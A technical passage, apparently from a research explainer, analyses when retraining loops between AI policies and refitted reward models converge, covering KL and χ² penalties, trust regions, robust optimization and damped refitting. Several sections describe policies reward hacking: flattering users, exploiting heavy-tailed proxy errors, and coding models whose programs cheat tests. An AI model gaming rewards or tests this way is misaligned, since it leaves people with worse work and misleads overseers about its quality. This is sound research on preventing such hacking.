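The earlier limit on sensitivity, κMD/2, therefore becomes MD/(2τ). M is the most that any score changes per unit change in the reward model's parameters, and D is the largest distance between two outputs. Since the theorem needs ε to be below γ/β, it guarantees convergence when

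τ > MDβ/(2γ).

In the compliment example, β equals γ, and M and D are both 1, so the rule requires τ above 0.5. The loop converges for any τ above 0.25, so the rule's threshold is twice as high as necessary. The rule also covers only changes in what the policy produces. If people start to rate the same output differently, the developer has to add that shift to ε.

The rule can require a far larger τ for a more realistic reward model. Suppose the model represents each answer as a vector of 1,000 numbers, with length at most 1, and scores it by a weighted sum of those numbers. Then M is 1 and D is at most 2. If the loss is half the squared error, the curvature in any direction is the average squared component of the answer vectors in that direction. The curvatures in 1,000 perpendicular directions add up to at most 1, so the smallest, γ, is at most 0.001. If β is 1, the rule can require a τ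 of 1,000. With scores between 0 and 1, training would then change the odds between any two answers by at most 0.1%.

The developer can also lower the required τ by penalizing large weights in the reward model. A penalty that adds 1 to γ reduces the required τ to about 1 but makes the reward model less accurate. A smaller τ than the rule gives may also be enough, because the rule is set for the worst case and different prompts may switch at different scores.

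### What does the penalty cost?

Suppose the reference model writes an excellent answer, which scores 1, on 1% of attempts and an ordinary answer, which scores 0, on the rest. At τ = 0.5, the trained policy writes the excellent answer 7% of the time. This rises to 36% at τ = 0.25, 89% at τ = 0.15 and 99.6% at τ = 0.1. A developer who kept τ above the compliment loop's threshold of 0.25 would give up most of the available improvement on these prompts.

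The KL penalty depends on how rare an answer was before training, so it holds back an excellent answer as much as an equally rare exploit with the same score.

The cap also depends on keeping τ fixed. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) notes that developers often adjust the coefficient during training to keep the KL divergence near a target. For the chatbot that was equally likely to cite and to flatter before training, a target of about 0.5 means choosing the higher-scoring habit 95% of the time, however small the difference in scores. If a refit moves the higher score from citing to flattering, the share of citations drops from 95% to 5%. The developer has to shrink τ towards zero to stay on target as the scores approach a tie, so no finite ε bounds the response.

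### Fixed and moving references

With a fixed reference policy and a fixed τ, the best policy depends only on the current reward model's scores, not on earlier ones, so the KL penalty bounds the sensitivity of the whole distribution map.

An entropy bonus, which rewards a policy for spreading its probability over many actions, gives the same cap. If there are N possible actions, entropy equals log N minus the KL divergence from the uniform policy, so the bonus is a KL penalty with a uniform reference. A uniform reference can suit an agent with four possible moves, but a language model that picks uniformly among 50,000 tokens (words or parts of words) writes gibberish. With τ = 0.25, a single good 100-token answer would have to score about 270 points higher than the gibberish to make up half of the outputs.

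An entropy bonus can also keep repeated retraining at a poor stable point. *Achieve Performatively Optimal Policy for Performative Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes a simulation with five states and four actions, where each action's reward equals the probability that the current policy gives it. Repeated retraining with an entropy coefficient of 0.5 started at the uniform policy and stayed there. Under that policy, every action has a reward of ¼ and leads to the same states, so retraining does not favor any of them. A policy that always took the same action would get a reward of 1 per step, which is more than the uniform policy's reward of ¼ plus its entropy bonus of 0.69.

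A *trust region* keeps each new policy close to the previous one. PPO, a common reinforcement learning algorithm, does this by clipping. Once an update has changed a token's probability by a set fraction, usually 20%, moving it further in that direction no longer improves the objective. *DAPO* (2025), a training report from ByteDance and two universities, points out that this restricts unlikely tokens more than likely ones. A token with a probability of 1% can rise only to about 1.2%, while a token at 90% has no effective limit, because a 20% increase would take it to 108%. Small steps also compound. If every update raised the 1% token's probability by the full 20%, it would pass 90% after 25 updates.

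A trust region limits how far the policy moves between refits, but it doesn't bound ε, which measures how much the data shifts relative to the change in the reward model. A refit that barely changes the scores can still move the policy in a new direction, as far as the trust region allows.

A developer could also penalize the KL divergence from the previous round's policy. Each round then multiplies the last policy's probabilities by exp(s/τ), so after t rounds

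π_t(a) ∝ p(a) · exp((s₁(a) + … + s_t(a))/τ).

If the KL penalty's reference is reset to the latest policy each round, the policy responds to the sum of all past scores, and its total movement can keep growing. Suppose an exploit starts at 1% of outputs and keeps a score advantage of 0.1 because no refit corrects it. With a penalty weight of τ = 1, its share rises to 1.1% and stays there if the reference is fixed, but reaches 99.6% after 100 rounds if the reference moves.

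A moving reference can still stabilize a loop if refitting corrects the exploit, because alternating scores largely cancel when added across rounds. With κ = 5 and a fixed reference, the share of compliments in the compliment loop alternates forever between 14% and 86%. If each policy starts from the last one, the share goes 62%, 47%, 51%, 50%. The loop then converges for any κ below 8, twice the limit with a fixed reference. A moving reference is therefore dangerous mainly when people never notice the exploit or never mark it down.

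### How much regularization does a retrained agent need?

In *performative reinforcement learning*, the developer retrains an agent, and its surroundings react. The agent replaces the reward model in the loop, so a penalty on the agent serves as γ in the convergence theorem, and the surroundings have their own κ.

Mandal and colleagues penalize the agent's *occupancy measure*, which records how often the agent takes each action in each state, counting later steps for less. The penalty is λ/2 times the sum of the squares of these numbers, so it encourages the agent to spread its visits. Their convergence theorem requires

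λ > 12·S^(3/2)·(2ε_r + 5Sε_p)/(1 − g)⁴.

Here S is the number of states, ε_r is the sensitivity of the rewards, and ε_p is the sensitivity of the movements between states. The discount factor g sets how far ahead the agent plans, and a value of 0.9 means about ten steps.

Even a small problem needs an enormous penalty. With 100 states, four actions, g = 0.9 and both sensitivities at 0.01, λ has to exceed 600 million. If rewards are at most 1 per step, the agent can earn at most 10 in total, while the penalty is at least 75 million however it behaves. The agent would effectively ignore its rewards and spread its visits as evenly as possible.

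Mandal and colleagues also show that, for a suitable λ, the stable policy earns less reward than the best response to the same environment by at most an amount of order S^(3/2)(ε_r + Sε_p)/(1 − g)⁶. In the example, this bound is about a billion, ignoring an unstated constant, while the agent can earn at most 10. They expect that a more careful analysis would tighten the bound.

In the grid-world experiments, retraining converged with much weaker penalties than the theorem's. With λ fixed at 1, it converged when the other agents responded smoothly enough, but not when their κ was 200. At κ = 10, it converged only if λ was large enough, and larger values made it converge faster. These results support the claims that sharper responders are harder to stabilize and that regularization can help, but not the size of the penalty in the theorem.

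That theorem depends on the number of states, which is a problem for any large application. *Performative Reinforcement Learning with Linear Markov Decision Process* (Mandal and Radanović, 2024) extends the convergence result to linear Markov decision processes, a standard theoretical model of problems with very many states. The extension still uses a regularized objective, and with finite data it also needs the deployed policy to cover the relevant behaviour well enough.

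An environment that reacts gradually can need less regularization. *Performative Reinforcement Learning in Gradually Shifting Environments* (Rank, Triantafyllou and colleagues, 2024) models a new environment that depends on both the previous environment and the deployed policy. Language-model policies may behave similarly when training continues from the last version. If the developer waits several rounds before each retraining, the required λ becomes proportional to how strongly the environment reacts to the current policy alone, so it can be much smaller when most of the change carries over from earlier rounds.

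Rank and colleagues tested this on a similar grid, where a second agent mixed its new response with its old policy. The method that settled fastest waited three rounds and then retrained on data from all three, giving more weight to recent rounds. This was true both when the second agent replaced half of its policy each round and when it replaced 15%.

Corrupted data limit how closely the loop can approach the stable policy. In *On Corruption-Robustness in Performative Reinforcement Learning*, Pollatos, Mandal and Radanovic (2025) let an adversary alter a fraction of the data in each round. Their method discards the values furthest from the median before averaging. It converges to a region around a stable policy, and the part of the error due to corruption grows with the square root of the corrupted fraction.

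In the paper's experiments on an 8-by-8 grid, the policies oscillated more under plain averaging as the false rewards grew, but hardly more under the trimmed version. The experiments used a λ of 0.001, whereas the paper's condition would require a λ above two million for rewards that react to the agent as these do. So loops can settle with a tiny fraction of the regularization that the proofs require, but a developer who relies on this has no guarantee.

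### What if a rare output has an enormous score?

Kwa and colleagues argue that a KL penalty offers little protection when a proxy's errors are *heavy-tailed*, meaning that extreme errors are rare but not exponentially rare. They show in Theorem 1 that if scores under the reference policy are heavy-tailed, some policy achieves an arbitrarily high average score with an arbitrarily small KL divergence from the reference policy.

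For example, suppose the chance that a reference answer scores above t is 1/t². Scores above 10,000 then occur once in 100 million answers. Those answers score 20,000 on average, so a policy that produces them once in 1,000 answers raises its average score by about 20, with a KL divergence of only about 0.01. If the chance were e^(−t) instead, a policy that produced answers scoring above 10,000 equally often would have a KL divergence of about 10.

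With heavy-tailed scores, Z, the average of exp(s/τ) under the reference, is infinite for every τ, so the softmax policy behind the design rule doesn't exist. The policies in Kwa and colleagues' theorem can also be no more useful than the reference model, because their gains may come entirely from the proxy's errors.

"Catastrophic Goodhart" mentions bounded rewards as a simple remedy. With scores between 0 and 1, Z is finite and the design rule applies again. The reward models tested in the paper also looked fairly safe. Starling 7B-alpha's scores for 16,000 answers from a Llama chat model followed a roughly normal distribution, which has light tails. An adversarial search found higher-scoring strings, but the reference model was extremely unlikely to write them. Using the highest-scoring string 1% of the time would have raised the average score by less than 0.03, at a KL divergence of about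 13.

That evidence covers one small and one medium-sized reward model, and Kwa and colleagues warn that future ones may differ. They also prove that when errors are light-tailed and independent of true quality, and true quality has no upper limit, weakening the penalty raises true quality without limit. A developer would then have no reason to choose a large τ. But Kwa and colleagues think the independence condition probably fails in practice, as it would if flattery tended to replace accurate criticism.

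### Would a χ² penalty work better?

*Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) recommends two changes to the KL penalty. One is to compare how often the trained and reference policies visit each state, instead of which actions they choose in each state. In a simulation of insulin dosing, giving slightly less insulin each time changes each action only a little but eventually produces dangerous glucose levels. The two comparisons are equivalent for a chatbot that gives a single answer, because there are no later states.

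The other change is to replace KL with the χ² divergence, which penalizes rare outputs much more heavily. If training makes an output 1,000 times likelier, that output contributes log 1,000, or about 7, to the average that defines KL, but 999 to the average that defines χ².

They prove a lower bound on true reward. Suppose the proxy and the true reward have a correlation of r under the reference policy, and measure both gains in standard deviations. The true gain is then at least

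(proxy gain − √((1 − r²)χ²))/r.

If r is 0.8, the proxy gain is 1 and χ² is 1, the true gain is at least 0.5. If χ² rises to 4, the lower bound drops to −0.25, so the true reward may have fallen. *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026) therefore proposes maximizing the proxy minus λ√χ², which keeps the policy closer to the reference when the proxy is less correlated with the true reward.

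In the experiments, comparing states mattered more than the choice of divergence. The insulin results, in thousands with higher being better, were:

| Training | True reward |
|---|---|
| Proxy with no penalty | −599.0 |
| Reference policy | −72.6 |
| KL on actions | −73.4 |
| χ² on actions | −74.8 |
| KL on states and actions | −48.9 |
| χ² on states and actions | −47.6 |
| True reward itself | −43.4 |

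For a language model, χ² raised the true score from 16.37 to 16.94 and KL raised it to 16.81. The 0.13 difference between the two is smaller than the variation between KL runs.

A penalty on √χ² protects the true reward but does not limit sensitivity. As the policy moves away from the reference in one direction, the expected score and √χ² both grow in proportion to the distance, so if a small move improves the penalized objective, the largest possible move improves it more. If two habits were equally common before training, the best policy keeps them equal while their scores differ by less than 2λ and switches entirely to the higher-scoring one once they differ by more. For a policy that gives single answers, penalizing χ² without the square root removes this jump. With a coefficient of τ/2, the limit on ε is again MD/(2τ), so the same design rule applies.

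### Do developers still use the KL term?

The use of KL penalties seems to differ between models trained on human preferences and models trained to solve problems with checkable answers. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* still presents the KL-penalized objective as standard for human feedback. According to *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, DPO, which trains a policy directly on pairs of preferred and rejected answers, also has a coefficient that sets the strength of the KL penalty against a frozen reference model.

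*DAPO* drops the KL penalty, arguing that it is unnecessary because a model learning to reason at length has to move far from its starting point. It keeps clipping but raises the upper limit from 20% to 28%, because standard settings had made the answers to some questions nearly identical early in training. The resulting system scored 50 points on the 2024 AIME, a mathematics competition, compared with 30 for the basic method it started from. *DAPO* reports the gains from its other changes but gives no figure for removing the KL penalty. *UloRL* (2025), which trains models to produce very long outputs, follows *DAPO* in omitting the penalty.

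These two reports show that removing the penalty is an accepted option for reasoning models, but they don't show how common it is, particularly in 2026. *DAPO* notes that the developers of leading reasoning models conceal key details of their training.

Removing the KL penalty is less risky in *DAPO*'s setting than it would be with a learned reward model. The reward is 1 for a correct final answer and −1 otherwise, and nobody refits that rule, so there is no refitting loop to stabilize. Such a loop does arise when developers patch a checker that the policy has learned to exploit, as they may have to with coding tests. Without a KL term, the objective itself does not bound κ, and how sharply the policy reacts to each patch depends on details such as how long training continues.

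## Which distance should measure the shift, and what changes for neural networks?

The convergence proof uses the Wasserstein distance in only one step, to limit how much the slope of the average loss changes, at one particular model, when the data change. Changes in the data that leave this slope alone don't affect convergence, so applicants who change their email addresses can make ε enormous without disrupting refitting. A distance between distributions limits the change in slope without requiring anyone to calculate it, and the choice of distance affects which responders seem to threaten convergence.

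Let g be any number computed from a data point, such as that point's contribution to the slope. When the data change, the average of g changes by at most

- the steepness of g times the Wasserstein-1 distance,
- the range of g (its maximum minus its minimum) times the total variation distance, or
- the standard deviation of g on the old data times √χ².

Here the χ² divergence is the sum of (new − old)²/old over all outcomes, and the KL divergence is the sum of new × log(new/old), where "new" and "old" are an outcome's probabilities. A bound on KL also bounds total variation, which is at most √(KL/2).

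Two cases show how far these measures can disagree. In the first, 1% of a chatbot's outputs move 100 units away in the space of features that describes them, and the rest stay where they were. In the second, every output moves 0.01 units, into a region that was empty before. The first case has three versions, depending on how common outputs already were at the destination:

| Change | Wasserstein-1 | Total variation | KL | χ² |
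|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% move 100 units, to where 1% already were | 1 | 0.01 | 0.004 | 0.01 |
| 1% move 100 units, to where one in a million were | 1 | 0.01 | 0.08 | 100 |
| 1% move 100 units, to where none were | 1 | 0.01 | infinite | infinite |
| All move 0.01 units, to where none were | 0.01 | 1 | infinite | infinite |

The shift in the first case is 100 times as large as in the second by Wasserstein distance, but a hundredth as large by total variation. KL and χ² are infinite whenever outputs reach a region that had zero probability before the shift, because both divide by the old probability. This holds however few outputs go there and however near the region is.

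Neither ranking is correct for every loss. If the loss's slope varies gently with the features, a move of 0.01 units hardly changes a refit, and total variation greatly overstates the effect. If the loss depends on which side of a cutoff an output falls, the same move can change the refit substantially. The Wasserstein distance is still 0.01, but the smoothness constant β is infinite, so the theorem gives no guarantee.

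The Wasserstein distance also depends on the chosen measure of distance between outputs. Suppose the distance between two programs is the share of characters that differ. A 1,000-character program with ten characters changed so that it passes every test is then 0.01 away from the honest version. If a reward model's slope differs as much between these two programs as between two unrelated ones, β has to be about 100 times larger, which offsets the small ε.

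A data point for a reward model also includes the reviewer's rating. If reviewers notice the trick and their ratings fall from 1 to 0, the Wasserstein distance rises to about 1. If they don't notice, it stays at 0.01. Refitting may then converge quickly even though every program cheats.

Li and Wai (2024), in *Stochastic Optimization Schemes for Performative Prediction with Nonconvex Loss*, put three of these measures in order. If no two data points are more than d apart, then

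W₁ ≤ d × (total variation) ≤ (d/2) × √χ².

A limit on χ² therefore implies a limit on the other two, but not the other way round. So a theorem that assumes a limit on χ² covers the fewest responders. The best-known convergence theorem for neural networks makes this assumption.

### Predictions instead of parameters

The original theorem doesn't apply to neural networks because it assumes a strongly convex loss, which even a very small network can lack. Suppose a network has two weights, a and b, and predicts ab for an outcome that is always 1, with loss ½(ab − 1)². The weights (1, 1) and (−1, −1) both predict perfectly, but the point halfway between them, (0, 0), has a loss of ½. A strongly convex loss can't have two minima with higher loss between them. The two sets of weights are also about 2.8 apart but make identical predictions, so a refit could jump from one to the other even if the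 data never changed.

The loss ½(p − 1)² is strongly convex in the prediction p = ab. Mofakhami, Mitliagkas and Gidel (2023) build their theorem in *Performative Prediction with Neural Networks* on this observation. They measure the distance between two models as the root-mean-square difference between their predictions on the data that existed before any deployment. This distance also seems to describe responders better, since loan applicants react to their scores rather than to the weights that produced them.

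Their theorem needs four constants:

- γ is the strong convexity of the loss in the predictions. It is 1 for half the squared error.
- B is the steepest slope of the loss in the predictions.
- ε_χ limits the response. For any two models, the χ² between the data they bring in is at most ε_χ times the squared distance between their predictions.
- C limits how rare deployment can make any input. It is enough that no input becomes more than C times rarer than it was originally.

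If the set of available models is convex, meaning that the average of any two models' predictions is also available, each refit multiplies the distance between two models by at most

√(C·ε_χ)·B/γ.

Below 1, refitting converges to a single set of predictions, though many different weights may produce it.

Like the original, the proof compares two estimates of a slope. The change in slope is the average of a product of three factors: the difference between the two refits' predictions, the slope of the loss (at most B), and the change in the data's probabilities. The Cauchy–Schwarz inequality bounds this average by the product of B, the distance between the refits, and √χ². That distance is an average over the new data, so the proof needs C to convert it back into an average over the original data.

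Mofakhami and colleagues also show that a Wasserstein limit would not have been enough. In their counterexample, the model predicts (a/ε)x, where a is between 1 and 3. Deploying it moves every input to x = εa, and the loss is lowest when the prediction is 3.75. Each refit therefore picks a new a whose product with the old one is 3.75. Starting from 1.5, refits alternate between 2.5 and 1.5 forever, however small ε is. The inputs move by only ε each time, but the model is so steep that the predictions change a lot. This is the second case from the table, a short move into an empty region, and χ² is infinite.

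### How strong a response does the theorem cover?

To test the theorem, Mofakhami and colleagues invented a response called *resample-if-rejected*, modelled on people who reword a social media post after a filter blocks it. The procedure draws an input from the original data and rejects it with probability f(x) + δ, where the model's prediction f(x) lies between 0 and 1 − δ. It keeps an accepted input and replaces a rejected one with a fresh draw, which it doesn't check.

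For this response ε_χ and C are both 1/δ, and B is 1 − δ for half the squared error. The factor is then (1 − δ)/δ, which is below 1 when δ is over 0.5.

That threshold doesn't apply to real networks, because a set of networks of one size is not convex. Representing the average of two networks with six hidden units each generally takes a network with twelve. The conference paper carries a notice that its theorem contained inaccuracies, and the corrected version adds a second part for non-convex sets. This part covers only squared error, doubles the factor, and guarantees only that refitting reaches a neighbourhood of the stable predictions. For resample-if-rejected, the doubled factor is below 1 when δ is over about 0.67.

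The size of the neighbourhood depends on how well the network can approximate the ideal predictions. If it can get within 0.01, the theorem's constants give a neighbourhood of about 0.05 at δ = 0.9, where predictions range from 0 to 0.1. At δ = 0.7 the neighbourhood is about 0.45, which is larger than the full range of predictions (0 to 0.3), so the guarantee rules out no possible prediction.

In the experiment, a bank repeatedly refitted a network with six hidden units on a public dataset of loan applicants, training it each round until the loss had practically stopped falling. Rejected applicants resampled only the features that are easy to change. The theorem covers this version if those features are independent of the rest, which they probably aren't in real credit data. Mofakhami and colleagues ran the loop with δ at 0.1, 0.4, 0.7 and 0.9. They report that it converged at 0.7 and 0.9,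 as the theorem predicts, and also with 8, 16 and 32 hidden units. The theorem makes no prediction at 0.1 and 0.4, so those runs don't test it. The researchers interpret the stable network as one that relies less on the features applicants can change.

The runs with a guarantee involve weak responses. At δ = 0.9, the procedure rejects each person with a probability between 90% and 100%, so that probability can vary with the model by at most 10 percentage points. At δ = 0.7, it can vary by up to 30. The procedure also can't make any input more than 2 − δ times as common as it was originally. By comparison, the share of hacked programs from the coding model that Beigi and colleagues trained rose from almost zero to about 65%.

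### What the χ² condition rules out

Mofakhami and colleagues acknowledge that χ² is finite only if the two distributions cover the same outcomes, and describe this restriction as the trade-off for dropping convexity in the parameters. The restriction may be acceptable for loan applicants, but for an AI policy it excludes the responder the objector worries about, which finds an exploit nobody has seen before.

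An optimist could reply that a policy trained with a KL penalty never enters a truly empty region, since it only reweights what the reference model could already write. That is correct, but χ² can be finite and still be huge. Take the earlier refit that lowered the chatbot's citation score from 0.90 to 0.88, just below flattery at 0.89:

| κ | Total variation | χ² |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.05 | 0.01 |
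| 100 | 0.46 | 1.1 |
| 1,000 | 0.9999 | 22,000 |

Total variation can't exceed 1, while χ² grows exponentially with κ. C grows too, because at κ = 1,000 the refit makes citations about 11,000 times rarer than before optimization. Even at κ = 10, if scores and ratings both run from 0 to 1, the theorem's factor is at least 7. So replacing parameters with predictions gives neural networks a convergence theorem, but for policies of this kind the theorem seems to apply only when optimization is very weak.

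Mofakhami and colleagues note that people often respond to a decision based on a prediction rather than to the prediction itself, and leave that case to future work. With a lending cutoff or best-of-n sampling, the data can change sharply even when the predictions hardly move.

### Settling for a small gradient

The theorem for networks assumes that every refit finds the best network for the current data, which nobody can guarantee in practice. Li and Wai instead study training by small gradient steps, which is what developers actually do. In their basic scheme, the developer deploys the model, draws a data point, takes one gradient step, and deploys again. The loss must be smooth in the parameters but needn't be convex.

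They also ask for less than a stable point. Their target is a model whose average loss gradient, on the data it brings in, is close to zero. Let L be the most that the loss changes for each unit that a data point moves, and σ the size of the random error in a single gradient. In the simplest version of their result, the squared gradient, averaged over the models deployed during a long run, ends up no larger than

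4Lε(σ + Lε).

If the loss is bounded, the same formula holds with ε measured in total variation and L equal to twice the largest loss.

Li and Wai avoid a cutoff on ε by assuming that the loss is bounded or changes at a limited rate with the data, which strongly convex losses may not satisfy. But the limit on the gradient grows with ε, and once ε is large enough, every model meets it. In the compliment example, with ratings of 0 or 1 and θ kept between 0 and 1, ε in total variation is κ/4 and the largest squared error is 1. With exact gradients (σ = 0), the formula limits the gradient to κ. No gradient in this example is larger than 2, so the result is only informative for κ below 2, whereas the original theorem guarantees convergence for κ up to 4.

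A small gradient is also weak evidence that a model is good. Bounded losses, such as the sigmoid loss Li and Wai use in an experiment, level off for badly wrong predictions. The sigmoid loss runs from 0 for a confidently correct answer to 1 for a confidently wrong one. At a loss of 0.99995, its slope is only about 0.00005, so a model that is confidently wrong about everything comes close to meeting the target. Because the result is an average over the run, it also doesn't show that the parameters stop moving.

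Random error matters more here than in the strongly convex case. With Lε = 0.1, the formula gives 0.44 when σ = 1 and 0.04 when gradients are exact. Larger batches of data reduce σ, and waiting longer between deployments also helps. With σ = 1 and 100 steps on each deployment's data, Li and Wai's limit is about 0.27, and it approaches 0.16 as the number of steps grows.

Their experiments partly support this. In a simulation with 800 data points and a linear model, the gradient fell quickly and then levelled off, at a higher value when the data responded more strongly. They also trained a network with 3,421 parameters to detect spam in 4,601 emails, while the senders altered their emails to lower the spam score. The network's gradient came close to zero, and making the senders respond ten times as strongly hardly changed this. Li and Wai suspect this is because they modelled each sender as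 moving in proportion to the local slope of the score. The score is nearly flat close to 0 and 1, so emails there would hardly move. A sender following the local slope also can't discover a distant exploit, so the experiment doesn't test a responder that jumps.

Zhao replaces strong convexity with weaker curvature conditions, which the loss must satisfy near its minimum on the data that the performative optimum produces. These conditions give the developer's true objective useful curvature, but Zhao also assumes that the optimum is a stable point and that the minimum is unique. A neural network's minimum is usually not unique, because swapping two hidden units usually leaves its predictions unchanged.

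### Can a developer choose to satisfy the bound?

Zhong, Liu and Liu (2025), in *Nonlinear Performative Prediction*, measure sensitivity by the change in the slope of the loss, without a distance between distributions. For two deployed models, they draw a line between the two refits and compare the slope along that line under each model's data. Their ε is the largest ratio of the difference in slope to the distance between the deployed models. Of the definitions here, this is the closest to what the proof uses.

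Their model is a kernel machine, not a neural network. It maps each input to a long list of features and takes a weighted sum, so its predictions can curve with the input while the loss stays strongly convex in the weights. Training minimizes

½‖θ‖² + w × (average prediction error),

where w sets how much the data count relative to the penalty on large weights. The contraction factor is εw. Zhong and colleagues say that ε is measurable and that w is "fully controllable by the user", so the developer can always choose a w small enough for refitting to converge.

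This argument has a gap, because ε depends on w. When w is small, each refit is w times an average of the data's features, so halving w halves every model's weights. If responders move in proportion to those weights, like the applicants in the credit simulation, smaller weights mean smaller shifts, and the method works. But some responders care only about which option scores best. Halving every score doesn't change their behaviour, so the data shift as much as before while the distance between the deployed models halves. This doubles ε, so εw is unchanged.

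Zhong and colleagues used responders of this second kind in their own tests on curved synthetic data. In one test, each data point moved to whichever of 100 random nearby positions had the lowest score. Successive models were still nearly identical, with cosine similarities above 0.98, where 1 means that two models point in the same direction. The loop settled in that test, but small values of w can't be relied on to make it settle in general.

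The results on real data are less stable. Zhong and colleagues used records of 440 Taiwanese companies, half of them bankrupt, and simulated companies that altered their figures and sometimes escaped bankruptcy. The average similarity between successive models was 0.79 for the weakest response and 0.51 for the strongest. A similarity of 0.51 is an angle of about 59 degrees, so the model was still changing a great deal between refits. Some of that change may be noise, because the sample is small and the outcomes are partly random. The method still had the highest similarity of the seven tested, and its accuracy fell only from 88% to 81%. These results are good evidence that it works better than the other six, but they don't show that it reached a stable point.

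The comparison with Mofakhami and colleagues' network is less informative because Zhong and colleagues compared its successive weights, and networks with very different weights can make the same predictions. The weights had almost no similarity, around 0.1 on the curved synthetic data, yet the network was 96–97% accurate when the data points moved, against 98% for the kernel machine. Comparing predictions would have been a fairer test.

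### Do robust methods cover unseen regions?

A developer can prepare for unexpected shifts by training against the worst distribution within a set distance of the expected one, an approach called *distributionally robust optimization*. How much this helps with new exploits depends on how that distance is measured.

*Distributionally Robust Performative Prediction* (Xue and Sun, 2024) uses KL divergence. The developer starts with a guess at the distribution map and looks for the model with the lowest worst-case loss over all maps within a chosen KL radius of the guess. If the true map is among them, the worst-case loss is an upper limit on the true loss. If the guess gives an exploit a probability of 0.1%, a radius of 0.37 covers a rise to 10%, and a radius of 6.9 covers a policy that always uses the exploit. The method therefore protects against misjudging how common a known exploit will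 become, but not against an exploit to which the guess gives zero probability, because no radius is large enough to include it.

A Wasserstein neighbourhood does include distributions that place data in new regions. In *Wasserstein Robust Performative Prediction via Lagrangian Relaxation*, Wang, Wang and Johansson (2026) consider an adversary that moves each data point to maximize the loss minus a penalty proportional to the squared distance moved. They prove that refitting against this adversary converges to a stable point.

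Squaring the distance makes long moves count much more than short ones. Moving every output by 0.01 units gives an average squared distance of 0.0001, while moving 1% of them by 100 units gives 100. A developer who allows an average squared distance of up to 1 is protected against the first change but not the second, so the method helps mainly with new exploits that resemble old data.

The proof also assumes what the objector disputes. The real responder must still have a finite ε in Wasserstein distance, and the loss must still be strongly convex in the parameters. The adversary's gain, after subtracting the cost, must also have a single peak for each data point, so that its best move changes smoothly with the model. Two separate exploits would violate this condition by creating two peaks.

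## Can slower or damped refitting tolerate larger shifts?

Most of the loops discussed so far move all the way to the best fit for the latest data at each update. Smaller corrections can stop a loop from overshooting, even when the responder is far more sensitive than the convergence theorem allows.

*Stochastic Optimization for Performative Prediction* (Mendler-Dünner, Perdomo and colleagues, 2020) uses the example of a car trip whose length depends on its own forecast. When the forecast is long, fewer people drive and the trip is quicker. Suppose the trip usually takes 30 minutes, and every extra minute in the forecast shortens it by two (a stronger reaction than the paper's example allows). A forecast of 35 minutes then leads to a trip of 20. A full refit changes the forecast to 20, but the trip then takes 50, so the error grows from 15 minutes to 30. Moving the forecast only a third of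 the way from 35 to 20 would set it at 30, and the trip would take 30 minutes.

### Moving part of the way

*Damping* means moving a fraction α of the way from the deployed model θ to its refit G(θ):

new θ = (1 − α)θ + αG(θ).

Damped refitting with α = 1 is ordinary refitting. Unlike a penalty with a fixed reference model, damping doesn't move the stable points, because a model that equals its own refit stays the same at any α.

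In the compliment loop, the refit changes by −κ/4 for each unit change in θ near the stable point of ½. A damped refit therefore multiplies a small error by 1 − α(1 + κ/4), and the error shrinks if

α < 8/(4 + κ).

That allows α up to 0.67 at κ = 8 and up to 0.08 at κ = 100, where the sensitivity is 25 times the theorem's limit. With κ = 8 and α = 0.5, a score starting at 0.6 moves to 0.46, 0.52, 0.49 and 0.51, whereas full refits end up alternating between 0.02 and 0.98. With κ = 100 and α = 0.05, it moves from 0.6 to 0.57, 0.54, 0.52 and 0.50. If α is too large, the score keeps alternating, but over a smaller range than with full refits. At κ = 8 and α = 0.8, it alternates between 0.24 and 0.76.

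With several parameters, the slope becomes a matrix, the *Jacobian* of the refit map, which records how much each refitted parameter changes when each deployed parameter changes. Its eigenvalues, λ, describe what one full refit does to a small error. A negative λ flips the error to the other side of the stable point, a positive one keeps it on the same side, and a pair of complex ones rotates it. Damping turns each λ into 1 − α(1 − λ), which has size below 1 when

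α < 2(1 − Re λ)/|1 − λ|²,

where Re λ is the real part of λ. So some small enough α makes the loop locally stable if every eigenvalue has a real part below 1. The original theorem needs every refit to bring models closer together, which forces every eigenvalue to have a size below 1, so damping admits much larger responses as long as they push back or rotate.

| Refit of θ | Eigenvalues | Full refits | Damped refits |
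|---|---|---|---|
| 1 − 1.5θ | −1.5 | overshoot further each round | settle if α < 0.8 |
| A becomes −2B, B becomes 2A | ±2i | spiral outwards | settle if α < 0.4 |
| 1 + 1.5θ | 1.5 | drift away | drift away more slowly |
| 0 if θ ≥ ½, otherwise 1 | none | alternate between 0 and 1 | alternate around ½ |

Damping can't stop the drift in the third row because each correction moves the model away from the stable point. At α = 0.1, the distance from that point grows by 5% a round instead of 50%. A reward model drifts like this if reviewers come to like a bad habit more as they see more of it.

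The last row is Perdomo and colleagues' jump, where the refit map has no derivative at ½. With α = 0.1, the prediction ends up alternating between 0.47 and 0.53. The loss falls from 1 to about 0.28, close to the lowest possible value of ¼, but the outcome still flips completely every round. A chatbot that responded this way would compliment everybody one week and nobody the next, even though its reward model barely changed.

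The eigenvalue rule is also only local. It guarantees convergence from nearby models, and a policy with several exploits may start a long way from the stable point. (In the compliment loop the guarantee covers every start, because the response is steepest at the stable point.)

### Gradient steps, and when to deploy them

Averaging the weights of two good neural networks can produce a bad one, as happened with the earlier two-weight network. Developers can avoid this by starting from the deployed network and taking a few small gradient steps, which has much the same effect as damping. For the loss ½(θ − z)², one gradient step of size η is exactly a damped refit with α = η.

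Perdomo and colleagues call this *repeated gradient descent*, with one step on the full distribution of data between deployments. Their Theorem 3.8 guarantees convergence for steps of size η up to 2/(β + γ) if

ε < γ/((β + γ)(1 + 1.5ηβ)).

Each step then multiplies the distance between two models by at most

1 − η(βγ/(β + γ) − εβ(1 + 1.5ηβ)).

With β = γ = 1, the limit on ε is 0.2 for the largest permitted step and approaches 0.5 as the steps shrink. Full refitting needs only ε < 1, so gradient steps look more fragile than full refits under this theorem.

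Mendler-Dünner and colleagues closed that gap by proving that gradient steps converge whenever ε is below γ/β, provided that the stable point isn't at the edge of the permitted range and the step size is (γ − εβ)/(2(1 + ε²)β²). At ε = 0.5, again with β = γ = 1, their bound guarantees that 99% of the error is gone within about 90 steps, compared with seven full refits.

They also proved that at or above γ/β, some problems can't be solved with any choice of step sizes. This is consistent with the damped loop converging at 25 times the limit, because their counterexample is the runaway loop from the table. The theorem's ε measures how far the data move but not in which direction, so any guarantee based on ε alone has to cover drift as well as overshooting.

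In practice, developers estimate gradients from samples, so they must also decide how many to collect before deploying. Mendler-Dünner and colleagues compare two schedules, both of which require ε < γ/β.

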